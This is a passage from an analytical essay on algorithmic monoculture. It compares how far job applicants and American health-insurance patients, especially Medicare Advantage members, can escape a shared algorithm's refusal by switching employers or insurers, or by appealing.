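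A critic could reply that monoculture shuts out the same people year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that polyculture can too. Suppose two firms each hire one person. The first ranks Ana, Ben, Cal and the second ranks Cal, Ben, Ana, so they hire Ana and Cal. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire the same two people, and Ben is still out of work. If the firms shared one list, any change in who came last would change who went without a job. So monoculture need not be worse in this respect, but how often it is depends on how much rankings change in practice. A candidate whose score depends on something lasting, such as slow reactions, may stay at the bottom of a shared list for years.

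#### When the number does change

The reply about numbers assumes that every firm fills its jobs, which may not happen if firms all pursue the same people, a problem economists call congestion. Suppose three firms have one job each, and each has time to interview two candidates. If they all interview the top two on a shared list, they can fill at most two of the three jobs, and a lower-ranked candidate who would have taken the third gets no interview.

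*Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) found that outcomes can improve drastically when firms respond strategically to a shared algorithm instead of all interviewing the top scorers. In the example, one firm would do better to interview the third and fourth people on the list, who have no other interviews. This gives people in the middle of the list some chance of being hired without any firm changing its algorithm. It helps people near the bottom less, because no firm has a reason to interview them.

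The reply also fails where deciders do not have a fixed number of places to fill. Hedden and Raghavan give the example of film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor. A more serious example is health insurance, because insurers do not approve a fixed number of operations. If five insurers used the same faulty rule about spinal surgery, all five would refuse the patients it misjudged, and no one else would get an operation in their place. If the five used independent rules, fewer patients would probably be refused by all of them.

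### Whether another application gets a fresh judgement

Although the number of jobless people is unchanged, Peng and Garg's model suggests that the warehouse applicant has more reason to try the supermarket's depot under polyculture. In the ten-firm example, a strong applicant under polyculture has a 21 per cent chance of a job if she sends one application and a 90.5 per cent chance if she sends ten. If the firms share one estimate of her, her chance is 60 per cent however many applications she sends, so she may as well apply only to the firm she likes best.

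Real markets fall somewhere between the two. Bommasani and colleagues found that applying to another of pymetrics's clients still helped, but each application helped less than it would have if the clients' decisions had been independent.

Hedden and Raghavan treat this as a question about agency, meaning people's ability to improve their prospects by their own efforts. They deny that monoculture leaves people helpless, because a sensible algorithm would consider things people can change, such as education. They see a system that passes one score from firm to firm as a caricature of monoculture. But pymetrics came close to such a system by reusing people's game results, so someone who had played badly could not soon show a second client that she had improved.

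Peng and Garg also argue that the extra chances under polyculture go mostly to people with the time and money to apply widely. They cite American college admissions figures showing that students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. In their model, a weaker applicant who applies everywhere can get a place ahead of a stronger one who applies to only a few firms, which also hurts the firms. This inequality is a good reason to make applying quicker and less expensive, but it does not show that people are better off when a second application is useless.

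#### When applying costs almost nothing

Language models can now write an application in seconds, so applying to more firms takes little extra effort. Peng and Garg's model did not include such tools, but it suggests what would happen if everyone used them. Suppose that in the ten-firm example each person applies to only two firms. The pass mark is 8.0, and a strong applicant has a 64 per cent chance of a job. If everyone else starts applying to all ten, the mark rises to 9.9, and a strong applicant who still applies to two has only a 38 per cent chance. She has to apply to more firms to keep up, although there are no more jobs.

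In the model, this flood of applications helps firms choose well, because each one brings another independent estimate. That assumes firms judge applications just as carefully when they receive more of them. An employer that receives five times as many may judge them more hastily or buy screening software, perhaps from the same vendor as its rivals. In that case, applicants who applied to more firms would have helped make the firms' judgements more alike. This is a guess about how employers would react, but pymetrics's clients already received far more applications than their recruiters could read.

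#### What the employer loses

A rejected applicant who goes elsewhere can hurt the employer only if she turns out to be good and a rival hires her. Under polyculture this happens fairly often. In the example with Ana, a firm that ranks her too low may lose her to a rival that ranked her correctly, though the firm probably never finds out.

Under monoculture, both firms use the same ranking, so if Ana is last on it, neither hires her. Neither firm loses her to the other, and neither sees someone it turned down doing well at its rival. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that the harm can continue at a low level without anybody noticing. Becker's argument about discrimination relies on the threat of a competitor that profits by hiring people others wrongly reject, and that threat is missing when competitors wrongly reject the same people.

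### Information and the case for pooling

Hedden and Raghavan think the strongest objection to monoculture is that it produces less information. Separate judges together know more about the candidates than one judge does, which is why they choose better in Peng and Garg's model. They may also learn more over time.

To study learning, Hedden and Raghavan used a standard problem in which people repeatedly choose between two options without knowing which is better. Each person picks the option with the better record so far. Under monoculture, everyone sees the same record, and if the better option has an unlucky start, people stop choosing it and never discover their mistake. Under polyculture, separate groups keep separate records, so an option that was unlucky in one group may do well in another. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, given enough time, monoculture is more likely than polyculture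 to misidentify the better option.

Hiring differs because two firms cannot employ the same person. Firms that share a ranked list must work down it, so they end up trying some lower-ranked people. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. Polyculture still led to better-performing hires and to records that better identified the best candidates. The simulation assumed that every firm sees how every other firm's employees perform, which real firms would be unlikely to allow.

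One proposed solution to the information problem with shared algorithms is an ensemble, in which a central system averages the firms' scores for each candidate and gives every firm the result. In a simulation with 1,000 candidates, firms made the best hires with the ensemble. Polyculture, where firms use different algorithms, came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did noticeably worse. In a simulation of repeated hiring, the ensemble clearly beat polyculture on performance and matched it on identifying the best candidates. So the information problem comes from relying on one poor source, which a shared algorithm does not have to do.

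Hedden and Raghavan admit that an ensemble may be impractical. Someone would have to reproduce the work of every firm it replaced, including each firm's tests and recruiters' opinions, which might defeat the purpose of buying an algorithm. Firms also have little reason to share their best information with competitors.

A perfect ensemble would solve the employers' problem but still leave some applicants without alternatives. It would misjudge fewer people, but anyone it did misjudge would get the same verdict at every firm. No employer would have a reason to doubt that verdict, because it would already include every firm's opinion. Fewer applicants would need to try another firm, but doing so would not help those who did.

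### Human consideration and lotteries

Creel has another answer to the argument that the number of jobs is fixed. In a manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, she argues that monoculture deprives applicants of a chance, meaning a score high enough to get a person to consider them. She relies on contractualism, the moral theory that a system is wrong if the people it burdens could reasonably reject it. On her view, people whom a shared algorithm screens out everywhere could reasonably reject that system if a cheap alternative would shut out fewer people, not just different ones.

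Hedden and Raghavan reply that an applicant has a chance until the algorithm rejects her, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance to win when the season began. They accept that an interview can bring confidence and practice, but doubt that being considered is worth much to someone who does not get the job, especially if she never learns she was considered.

The number of people recruiters consider can vary even when the number of jobs is fixed. Suppose 200 people apply to ten firms, each with one job and time for 20 interviews. If all ten firms interview the top 20 on a shared list, recruiters meet only 20 people. If each firm instead interviews the top ten and picks its other ten at random from the remaining applicants, recruiters meet about 89 people. Ten people get jobs in either case, so Hedden and Raghavan's measure does not change, while Creel's changes more than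 fourfold.

Being considered also matters for exit, even if it has no value in itself. A recruiter who meets an applicant can disagree with the algorithm, so the applicant gets a fresh judgement. And the employer gets evidence about the algorithm's mistakes that it would otherwise never see. Some lenders approve a few borrowers below their cut-off for the same reason.

Creel prefers that individual firms add chance to their screening. The Rutgers Center for Cognitive Science (2024) describes a talk in which she proposed judging the fairness of all the decisions a person faces, instead of one model at a time. She and Hellman have also proposed banning any one company's algorithm from dominating a whole sector of hiring or lending. Adding chance has an advantage over such a ban, because language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Breaking up a vendor might therefore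 leave applicants facing several companies whose models rate them much the same, whereas independent random draws would differ even if every firm used the same model.

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, base their case on the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness. Broome held that when something cannot be shared, people with equal claims to it should have equal chances of getting it, and people with weaker claims should have smaller chances rather than none. Jain, Creel and Wilson add that always choosing the same people prevents decision-makers from learning about the others.

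Hedden and Raghavan object that job candidates do not have equal claims, and that Broome found it plausible, but did not argue, that people with slightly weaker claims should get a chance. They also show that adding randomness does not always bring a system closer to Broome's ideal. If fairness required giving Ana a 90 per cent chance of a job and Ben a 10 per cent chance, giving Ana the job outright would be closer to that than tossing a coin.

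Their objection weighs against a lottery among all applicants, but less against one that favors higher scores or decides only between people the algorithm can barely tell apart. A firm might keep several models that are about equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people, and pick one at random for each application. Its decisions would be nearly as good, and an applicant whom one model misjudged would sometimes be assessed by another. If the algorithm is much better than chance and the scores are far apart, a lottery worsens decisions more, and the people it displaces have a fair complaint.

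Lotteries help an applicant who tries another firm only if each firm draws separately. If a vendor drew one random number per person and stored it, as pymetrics stored game results, one unlucky draw would count against her at every firm that used the vendor. A firm that runs a lottery also gives up some interviews with higher-scoring applicants. It learns something about its algorithm in return, but a rival may hire the good people it finds, and no applicant can push it to run a lottery by applying elsewhere.

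## Leaving a health insurer

Trying another employer takes the warehouse applicant an hour or two. A patient who changes health insurer may lose his surgeon, spend a lot of money or have to wait most of a year, and the burden is usually heaviest for people who are already ill. So the third condition for exit, that leaving is not too burdensome, is harder to meet in health insurance than in hiring. The best evidence comes from the United States, especially from Medicare, the federal program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities.

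### Who chooses the insurer, and when

Many Americans do not choose their insurer, or choose from a short list that someone else drew up. In 2022, 49 per cent of the population had insurance through an employer, 21 per cent had Medicaid and 15 per cent had Medicare, according to *Comparison of prior authorization across insurers* (Gupta, Fein and colleagues, 2024). An employer may offer one plan or several. Staff who dislike all of them can buy their own insurance, but they usually lose the employer's contribution to the premium.

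States that use private insurers to run Medicaid often choose them by inviting bids. When an insurer loses its contract, its members have to switch insurers whether or not they were unhappy. *A Change of Plans* (Politzer, 2023) found that people who had to switch saw primary care doctors less often and got fewer prescriptions, including for chronic conditions. Since they had not decided to leave, this is good evidence of the harm done by switching itself.

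Switching insurers is hard partly because patients must start again under new rules. They may lose doctors or drugs they have had for years, as the health policy researcher Sabrina Corlette explained in HealthDay's *Patients face a thicket of red tape*. Many insurers have pledged to honor a previous insurer's approvals for 90 days, but the pledge is voluntary, and it doesn't help the man who needs a spinal operation because he has no approval to transfer.

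He may also have to wait. Suppose he is 70 and in Medicare Advantage. People with Medicare can change their coverage each autumn, effective 1 January, and Medicare Advantage members can change again between January and March (Balkan, Shroff and Meyers, *Medicare Advantage Rapid Disenrollment Trends*, 2025). If his insurer refuses the operation in April, he will usually have to stay with it until the end of December.

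People do use these periods. A national survey cited in *Medicare Plan Switching Among Beneficiaries With and Without a History of Cancer* found that 15 per cent of people with Medicare had changed their coverage in the past two years, and another 6 per cent had wanted to but had not. Balkan and colleagues found that the share of people who left a new Medicare Advantage plan within the first few months rose from 4 per cent in 2017 to 12.2 per cent in 2022.

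Insurers also leave their members by withdrawing plans. Fierce Healthcare reported a study by researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and elsewhere, which found that about 1 per cent of Medicare Advantage members lost their plans this way each year from 2018 to 2024, 6.5 per cent in 2025 and 10 per cent in 2026.

### The way back to traditional Medicare

The obvious alternative for a Medicare Advantage member is traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly and seldom requires approval first. Any member can switch to it during the enrollment periods. But patients in traditional Medicare pay part of each bill, often 20 per cent, with no yearly limit. In 2024, 46 per cent of them covered that share with Medigap, supplementary insurance from private companies.

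According to *Medigap Guaranteed Issue Requirements* (Freed, Issaka and colleagues, 2026), federal law bars Medigap insurers from refusing people aged 65 or over, or charging them more because of their health, during the six months after they join the part of Medicare that covers doctors' services. After that, insurers in most states can do both. About 74 per cent of Medicare Advantage members, or 20.9 million people, had a condition in 2023 that could lead to refusal.

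Spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spine that surgeons often operate on, is one of those conditions. A Medigap company can also turn somebody down because a doctor has recommended surgery that hasn't happened yet. So the recommendation that his insurer rejected could prevent the man from buying the cover he needs to leave.

Liu, Pittman and colleagues (2024), in *Medigap-guaranteed issue associated with Medicare Advantage disenrollment*, use the cancer drug Opdivo to show how much money is at stake. In traditional Medicare, a patient's 20 per cent share came to about 10,200 dollars a year. Medicare Advantage's yearly limit on patient costs would have capped this at 6,700 dollars in 2019. With traditional Medicare and a Medigap policy at 200 dollars a month, the patient would have paid about 2,400 dollars a year. Traditional Medicare was therefore the least expensive choice for a patient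 who could get Medigap and the most expensive for one who could not.

Companies have a reason to refuse. If people could wait until they fell ill to buy Medigap, everyone's policies would cost more. A study commissioned by Minnesota estimated that premiums would rise by 6 per cent in the first year if people could buy a policy every year regardless of health. The state has since introduced a narrower right that people can use once between the ages of 65 and 70. Companies can charge those who use it 15 per cent extra at first and 35 per cent by 2030.

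Connecticut, Massachusetts, Maine and New York require companies to accept anyone aged 65 or over for Medigap at least once a year. Elsewhere, people who join Medicare Advantage when they first qualify for Medicare at 65 usually have the right to leave within a year and buy Medigap. Members also regain that right if the insurer withdraws their plan. A member whose insurer drops him can therefore buy Medigap on terms he could not get by leaving in protest.

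### Who leaves

No published study seems to follow people from a refusal to their next choice of insurer. The closest evidence is a survey of 3,600 people, described in the University of Michigan's *What makes someone leave a Medicare Advantage plan?* Members who left their plan were much more likely than those who stayed to have had trouble getting care. Dissatisfaction with cost did not predict leaving once the researchers took other complaints into account. People in poor health were more than twice as likely as other members to report trouble getting care, and such trouble was especially likely to send people back to traditional Medicare. Refusals are one cause of this trouble, but so are long waits and short lists of doctors.

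Other patients respond to a refusal without changing insurer. The Commonwealth Fund's *How health insurance coverage denials affect Americans* reports that about 40 per cent of those whose insurer refused prior authorization said this delayed their care, and 28 per cent said their health got worse. Three in ten spent more money, in some cases because they paid for the treatment themselves. Paying for treatment is a kind of exit from the insurer's decision, but the insurer keeps both the premium and the money it saved by refusing.

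Whether sick people leave more often than healthy ones depends heavily on whether they can get Medigap. Liu and colleagues followed 2.8 million people who were in Medicare Advantage throughout 2019 and counted how many had moved to traditional Medicare in 2020. They counted separately the people who had received one of ten very expensive drugs.

| State's rules for Medigap companies | Left, among people who received a costly drug | Left, among everyone else |
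|---|---|---|
| Must accept everyone and ignore health when setting prices | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Must ignore health when setting prices, but can refuse people | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Neither | 1.1% | 1.0% |

In the states with no protections, very sick people left at almost the same rate as everyone else. They have the most to gain from leaving, so this suggests they were not free to go. However, only 1,105 people in the first group of states had received one of the drugs, so the 4.8 per cent is about 53 people. An earlier study found no clear difference between states when it counted all members together, but it did find that people who left in states without protections were more likely to return to Medicare Advantage a year later, perhaps because they learned the price of Medigap only after leaving.

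Kwon, Jazowski and colleagues (2025), in *Medigap Protection and Plan Switching Among Medicare Advantage Enrollees With Cancer*, found the same pattern in a much larger group, 180,057 people with a new cancer diagnosis. Those in states that guaranteed access to Medigap were 2.5 percentage points more likely to switch to traditional Medicare, an increase of 120 per cent. That implies switching rates of about 2 per cent in the other states and between 4 and 5 per cent in the protected ones.

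Even in the protected states, about 95 per cent of new cancer patients stayed. Some were probably content with their plan, and others may not have wanted to deal with insurance paperwork during chemotherapy. A 2019 rule change gave Medicare Advantage members until the end of March to leave and let them move to another Medicare Advantage plan, with no need for Medigap. *The effect of providing Medicare Advantage enrollees diagnosed with cancer additional time* found that patients with a new diagnosis rarely used the option, which slightly supports the paperwork explanation.

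People who have both Medicare and Medicaid don't usually need Medigap, because Medicaid pays their share of the bills. They leave Medicare Advantage plans far more often than other members do. In *Enrollment in Dual-Eligible Special Needs Plans and Disenrollment Rates*, 28.2 per cent of those in standard Medicare Advantage plans in 2021 had left by 2022, compared with 8.1 per cent of those in plans that fully combine the two programs. This group also differs from other members in income and health, so Medigap cannot explain all of the difference in how often they leave. But the difference between the two kinds of plan suggests that people who can afford to leave often do when a plan suits them badly.

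### What the insurer loses

An insurer may gain when a sick member leaves, because the profit it expects from him can be negative. This profit is M in the inequality for the deployer's loss, q(M + rD) > S. In Medicare Advantage, Medicare pays insurers more for members whose diagnoses predict higher costs (risk adjustment), so illness alone does not make M negative. M becomes negative when a member costs more than Medicare pays for people with similar diagnoses.

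The people who leave often seem to be members of this kind. KFF's *Medicare Spending was 27% More for People who Disenrolled from Medicare Advantage* (2024) compared people who moved to traditional Medicare in 2022 with similar people who had always been in it. After KFF adjusted for differences in health, Medicare spent $2,585 more per person that year on those who had switched. About a third of the difference went to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. Insurers review requests for this care closely.

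Suppose that, if these people had stayed, their insurer would have received exactly what similar people cost traditional Medicare and paid for all the care they went on to get. It would have lost 2,585 dollars on each of them in the year, so M would be −2,585. Suppose also that the insurer wrongly refuses stays in nursing facilities, which cost traditional Medicare about 16,000 dollars each on average. If a deterred customer is worth 3,000 dollars (D), then even if every wrongly refused patient left, each would have to deter more than six profitable customers before the insurer would make more money by approving the stays.

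The real loss on such members is probably smaller. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, estimates that insurers receive 122 per cent of what Medicare would spend on similar people. An insurer that reviews requests would also pay for less care than traditional Medicare does, and some of the care people got after leaving may have been treatment they had postponed. But even if M were zero, each patient who left would have to deter more than five customers.

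Medicare adds a penalty that does not depend on who leaves. It rates each plan from one to five stars, based partly on member surveys, and the rating affects how much Medicare pays the insurer. A plan that upset enough members could be paid less for all its members, including healthy ones who never asked for an expensive treatment. The Michigan researchers found that people in plans with few stars were also more likely to leave. But refusals affect only a small part of the rating, so an insurer can refuse a lot of nursing care and still earn a good rating.

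An insurer that expects a member to leave soon has less reason to pay for care that will save money only years later. In a dissertation on people who change insurer, Chughtai (2025) used the term "corporate moral hazard" for insurers becoming stricter because they expect members to leave. Frequent switching, which is supposed to discipline insurers, could therefore make their decisions worse.

### The companies behind the insurers

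Most patients have few insurers to choose from. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, studied 384 metropolitan areas using 2024 data. It found that the commercial insurance market was highly concentrated in 97 per cent of them, and the Medicare Advantage market in the same share. In 47 per cent of areas, one insurer had at least half of the commercial market. Nationally, UnitedHealth had 30 per cent of the Medicare Advantage market, Humana 19 per cent and CVS, which owns Aetna, 12 per cent.

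A "highly concentrated" market can still give patients several insurers to choose from. Under the federal merger guidelines that the AMA used, a market is highly concentrated if the squares of the firms' percentage shares add up to more than 1,800. Five insurers with 20 per cent each would score 2,000. The AMA also has an interest in the subject, because it represents doctors, who negotiate their fees with these insurers.

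The same company may review a patient's requests even after the patient changes insurers. An investigation by ProPublica and the Capitol Forum found that EviCore, the largest firm that reviews requests for insurers, worked for more than 100 of them and covered about 100 million people, or one in three insured Americans. Cigna has owned EviCore since 2018, but EviCore's clients included Cigna's competitors UnitedHealthcare and Aetna, so a Cigna subsidiary could still review the requests of a patient who left Cigna for one of them. The second-largest firm, Carelon, belongs to another insurer, Elevance.

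Patients may not know which company decided their case. Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old welder in Ohio, was short of breath, and his doctor requested a test in which a catheter goes into the heart. UnitedHealthcare refused it as "not medically necessary" and disclosed in one sentence of small type that EviCore had made the decision. EviCore refused a second request and approved a less expensive test instead. Cupp died of cardiac arrest the day after that test. Of four heart specialists ProPublica consulted, three thought the catheter test was appropriate and one would have started with the less expensive test.

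EviCore's software estimates the chance that a reviewer would approve each request. It can approve requests but cannot refuse them, so it sends those below a cut-off to nurses and doctors. Former employees called this cut-off "the dial". A request with an 80 per cent chance is approved automatically if EviCore sets the cut-off at 75 per cent, but goes to a reviewer, who might refuse it, if the cut-off is 95 per cent. Cigna replied that EviCore uses algorithms only to speed up approvals. Even if that is true of every decision, EviCore could still cause more refusals by raising the cut-off, because more requests would go to reviewers.

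Because of the dial, two insurers can share a review firm and still refuse different numbers of people. According to ProPublica, when doctors or employers with their own health plans object to too many refusals, an insurer can ask EviCore to approve more, and EviCore resets the dial. Hirschman thought the threat of exit gave complaints their force. An employer with thousands of staff can make that threat because it can take a valuable contract elsewhere, but a single patient can't.

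The best Medicare Advantage figures on a shared reviewer are for naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary whose nH Predict program is the subject of a lawsuit. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a June 2026 report by the health department's inspector general, examined 19 insurers' decisions on requests for skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. NaviHealth handled half of the requests and refused 14 per cent of them. Insurers that reviewed requests themselves refused 11 per cent, and other contractors refused 9 per cent. The inspector general's second report found larger gaps for more intensive care. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, naviHealth refused 73 per cent of requests for long-term hospitals and 68 per cent for inpatient rehabilitation.

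Many insurers and review firms also license written medical criteria from two publishers, MCG and InterQual. MCG belongs to the media company Hearst and InterQual to UnitedHealth. There seems to be no reliable public figure for how many requests are decided using each publisher's criteria. Shared criteria could lead insurers to refuse the same patients, though those refusals could be correct if the criteria follow good medical evidence.

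The state regulators' survey of insurers' use of AI does not show how many insurers share a model, just as a hiring vendor's customer count does not show how many employers do.

### How differently insurers decide

Although few companies are involved, they refuse requests at different rates. Among the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers that KFF examined, the share of ordinary requests refused in 2025 ranged from 5 per cent at Elevance to 17 per cent at UnitedHealth. Among large insurers on HealthCare.gov, it ranged from 3 to 25 per cent. UnitedHealth's rate also varied by market, at 11 per cent in Medicaid and 21 per cent on HealthCare.gov.

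Refusals per member are a fairer way to compare insurers, because some review far more treatments than others. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives the figures needed to calculate them.

| Insurer, 2024 | Requests per member | Share refused in full or in part | Refusals per 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | 13 |
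| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 13 |
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 13 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 36 |

Elevance's denial rate is about a third of UnitedHealth's, but it refuses just as many treatments per member. Centene's denial rate is slightly below UnitedHealth's, but it refuses nearly three times as many treatments per member. Centene's members may be poorer or sicker, which could explain part of the difference.

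The inspector general avoided this problem by comparing requests for one kind of care at a time. The 19 insurers covered 29.3 million people, about 86 per cent of Medicare Advantage members according to PALTmed (2026), an association for nursing-home clinicians. They refused between 0.4 and 23 per cent of requests for skilled nursing facilities. For long-term hospitals, MedCity News (2026) reports refusal rates of 80 per cent for CVS, 72 for Humana and 71 for UnitedHealth, against 42 per cent for the other insurers combined.

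Insurers refused 40 per cent of requests for people who already lived in nursing homes and 11 per cent of the rest, so an insurer with many such members will look harsher even in these comparisons. The inspector general recommended that Medicare's regulator find out why the rates vary so much, but the regulator neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation.

Insurers also disagree about which treatments need approval. A 2026 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* used a language model to read the manuals that Aetna, Humana and UnitedHealthcare wrote for doctors about their commercial plans. According to AJMC's *Commercial Insurer Prior Authorization Rules Remain Highly Fragmented* (2026), the three insurers required approval for 4,645 billing codes between them. All three required it for only 638 of these, or 14 per cent, while 66 per cent needed approval at just one. An earlier preprint,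 *Variation and Standardization in Prior Authorization Requirements*, also included Anthem's California business and found that all four insurers required approval for only 157 of 5,475 codes, or 3 per cent. The overlap tends to shrink as researchers add insurers, so neither figure is a general measure of agreement.

The *Annals* study excluded outside review firms such as EviCore, so insurers may appear to have different rules for a treatment only because one handles it itself and another sends it to such a firm. Humana has since left the employer market (BenefitsPRO, 2026), so employers have less variety than the study found.

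Gupta and colleagues did a similar comparison for five Medicare Advantage insurers in 2021. Of 14,130 services, 4,044 needed approval from at least one insurer and 239 from all five. This overlap is small, but far larger than chance would produce. The strictest insurer required approval for 2,971 services, or 21 per cent. If all five had picked that many independently, they would have agreed on fewer than six. Insurers agree most about expensive treatments. The 239 services made up 2 per cent of the list but 12 per cent of spending. Among drugs given by doctors, those that needed approval from all five made up about half of spending.

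Aaron Schwartz, one of Gupta's co-authors, told Penn LDI, a health economics institute, that nobody knows which insurer's approach is best, but "these very different strategies can't all be correct". Some insurers must be refusing good care or paying for useless care. Still, the variety gives some support to the market argument, because a patient whom one insurer refuses may well find another that would have paid, or would not have required approval.

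Health insurance therefore comes closer than hiring to meeting the second condition, that the alternatives decide differently, although less so for the most expensive care. Exit fails mainly for other reasons. A patient can't tell from the published figures which insurer would approve his operation, he may have to wait months to switch, and Medigap companies can refuse to cover him if he tries to return to traditional Medicare. A patient who needs a nursing facility after a stroke can't wait at all. The insurer may also save money when such a patient leaves.

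### Prior authorization in traditional Medicare

Returning to traditional Medicare also no longer guarantees that a patient avoids prior authorization. Since 2021 the program has required approval for spinal nerve stimulators and one kind of neck surgery, so some back patients would face a review there too. It refused 22.9 per cent of the requests it reviewed in 2024, a much higher share than in Medicare Advantage. But it reviewed only about 2 requests per 100 people, so it refused about 0.5 per 100, compared with about 13 per 100 members in Medicare Advantage.

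On 1 January 2026 the government started a pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, which requires approval for more services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. These include some treatments for orthopedic pain, electrical nerve stimulators, skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal, and devices for incontinence. The government chose services it considered prone to fraud or waste, and it is testing whether AI and similar technology can help review them.

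Patients in those states do not seem to have a way to opt out. They could pay for the treatment themselves, or perhaps travel to a state outside the pilot. They could also join Medicare Advantage, but 99 per cent of its members need approval for some services. Someone who gave up a Medigap policy to join for the first time would have a year to go back and get the same policy. After that, companies in most states could refuse to sell them a Medigap policy.

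If the pilot led people to leave traditional Medicare for Medicare Advantage, the government would lose money, because it pays Medicare Advantage insurers more than it would spend on the same people itself. It would also struggle to tell that the pilot was the cause, since many people join these plans each year for their dental benefits and lower bills.

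## Appeals, complaints and lawsuits

A patient who cannot easily change insurer can still object to a refusal, and so can a job applicant who suspects that her next employer uses the same software. How much an objection achieves depends on what the other side must do in response. Frey and Schneider called voice effective when it has a binding result under known rules. For decisions that involve algorithms, this definition can usefully be split into three tests.

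1. Someone must answer. The deployer or vendor has to give the person reasons, so an automatic acknowledgement doesn't count.
2. The decision can change. Whoever answers has the power to reverse it.
3. The rule behind the decision can change. The objection can lead to a new cut-off, criterion or model.

A successful challenge helps people who never objected if it changes the rule behind the decision. Otherwise, the next patient with the same condition gets the same refusal.

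People can object alone, together or in court. An insurer has to answer a patient's appeal, and it can reverse its refusal without changing its criteria. Protesters usually want a different rule, but nobody has to reply to them. A judge can make a company produce documents, pay compensation and stop a practice, but a lawsuit takes years and usually needs a lawyer. Most rejected job applicants have no formal appeal, so the warehouse applicant can send an email that the employer may ignore, or start a lawsuit that she probably can't afford.

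### How organisations resist

Researchers call people's ability to challenge such decisions contestability. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes challenging a system from dodging it. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of dodging, in which Amazon drivers put stickers over the cameras that were watching them. This blocked the cameras' view but did not involve asking Amazon to change anything.

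Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes in which people made specific demands of whoever built, ran or oversaw an AI system, and found six ways in which organisations resisted. Arkansas used four of them. Its Medicaid program had adopted an algorithm called RUGS to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would get, and nearly half of them lost many hours. Officials justified the algorithm as "much more objective" than human assessors. They played down the harm by pointing to people who had gained hours. When some of those affected sued, the state tried to restrict the challenge by arguing that they had to go through its own procedures first, but the court rejected that argument. The state also made concessions to individual plaintiffs while refusing to audit or change the system.

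The other two are denying responsibility and withholding information. Air Canada tried to deny responsibility when its chatbot misled a customer about fares, arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". When people sued Idaho over cuts to their Medicaid care budgets, the state tried to withhold its formula by claiming it was a trade secret. The plaintiffs then stopped attacking the formula and argued that the state had cut their care without giving them a real chance to object, which led to a settlement in 2017. People whose care the state had cut kept their original budgets, but by 2026, fourteen years into the dispute, Idaho had still not finished replacing the system.

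Pi and colleagues relied on public sources, so their cases leave out disputes that organisations settled quietly or that people gave up on early. Their list describes what organisations do once a dispute becomes public, but it can't show how often organisations resist.

### What appeal figures can show

Health insurance has the best figures on individual appeals. In 2024, according to KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed about 470,000 of those refusals (11.5 per cent) and did not appeal the other 3.6 million. Insurers reversed about 380,000 of the appealed refusals (80.7 per cent) in full or in part, which is about 9 per cent of all refusals.

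Patients and doctors choose which refusals to appeal, and those may be quite unlike the rest. The 80.7 per cent may therefore not apply to the untested refusals, though if it did, another 2.9 million of them would have been wrong. For example, two imaginary insurers might each refuse 1,000 requests, with appeals always reaching the right answer.

| | Insurer that is wrong 15% of the time | Insurer that is wrong 70% of the time |
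|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals that patients appeal | 93 of 150 (62%) | 93 of 700 (13%) |
| Correct refusals that patients appeal | 22 of 850 (3%) | 22 of 300 (7%) |
| All appeals | 115 | 115 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 81% | 81% |

Both insurers would publish the same figures, which match the real ones for 2024. The first column shows what would happen if doctors appealed mainly when they were sure of their case. The second shows what would happen if most wrongly refused patients were too ill, too busy or too poorly informed to appeal.

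To tell these apart, somebody has to review refusals that nobody appealed. The health department's inspector general did this with a random sample of refusals that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued during one week in June 2019, and concluded in 2022 that 13 per cent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That figure is much closer to the first column, although insurers' practices may have changed since.

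A reversal doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. People's choice of which refusals to appeal also doesn't fully explain why reversal rates differ between insurers. If people appealed only their strongest cases, insurers with the lowest appeal rates should lose the largest share of appeals. Kaiser's members appealed 1.6 per cent of refusals and won 51 per cent of those appeals, both the lowest rates among the large insurers. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, so its refusals may differ from other insurers' from the start.

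#### Comparing insurance programs

For 2025, KFF reports overturn rates of 67 per cent in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in Medicaid plans run by private insurers and 43 per cent on HealthCare.gov. KFF measured Medicare Advantage differently in 2024, so the drop from that year's 80.7 per cent doesn't show that insurers became less willing to reverse denials. The 2024 figure pools the appeals that Medicare Advantage insurers reported to the government. The 2025 figure covers only non-urgent requests at six large insurers, and it weights each insurer's percentage by its number of members because insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received.

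The weighting alone can make a large difference. Suppose two insurers have the same number of members. One receives 900 appeals and reverses its decision in 90 per cent of them, and the other receives 100 and reverses its decision in 40 per cent. Pooling the appeals gives an overturn rate of 85 per cent, while weighting by members gives 65 per cent.

The gap between Medicare Advantage and the other two programs may be real. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The inspector general has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to look closely at the first appeal. The other programs have no automatic outside medical review. Patients with private insurance can ask for one, but they have to know about it and take another step while ill.

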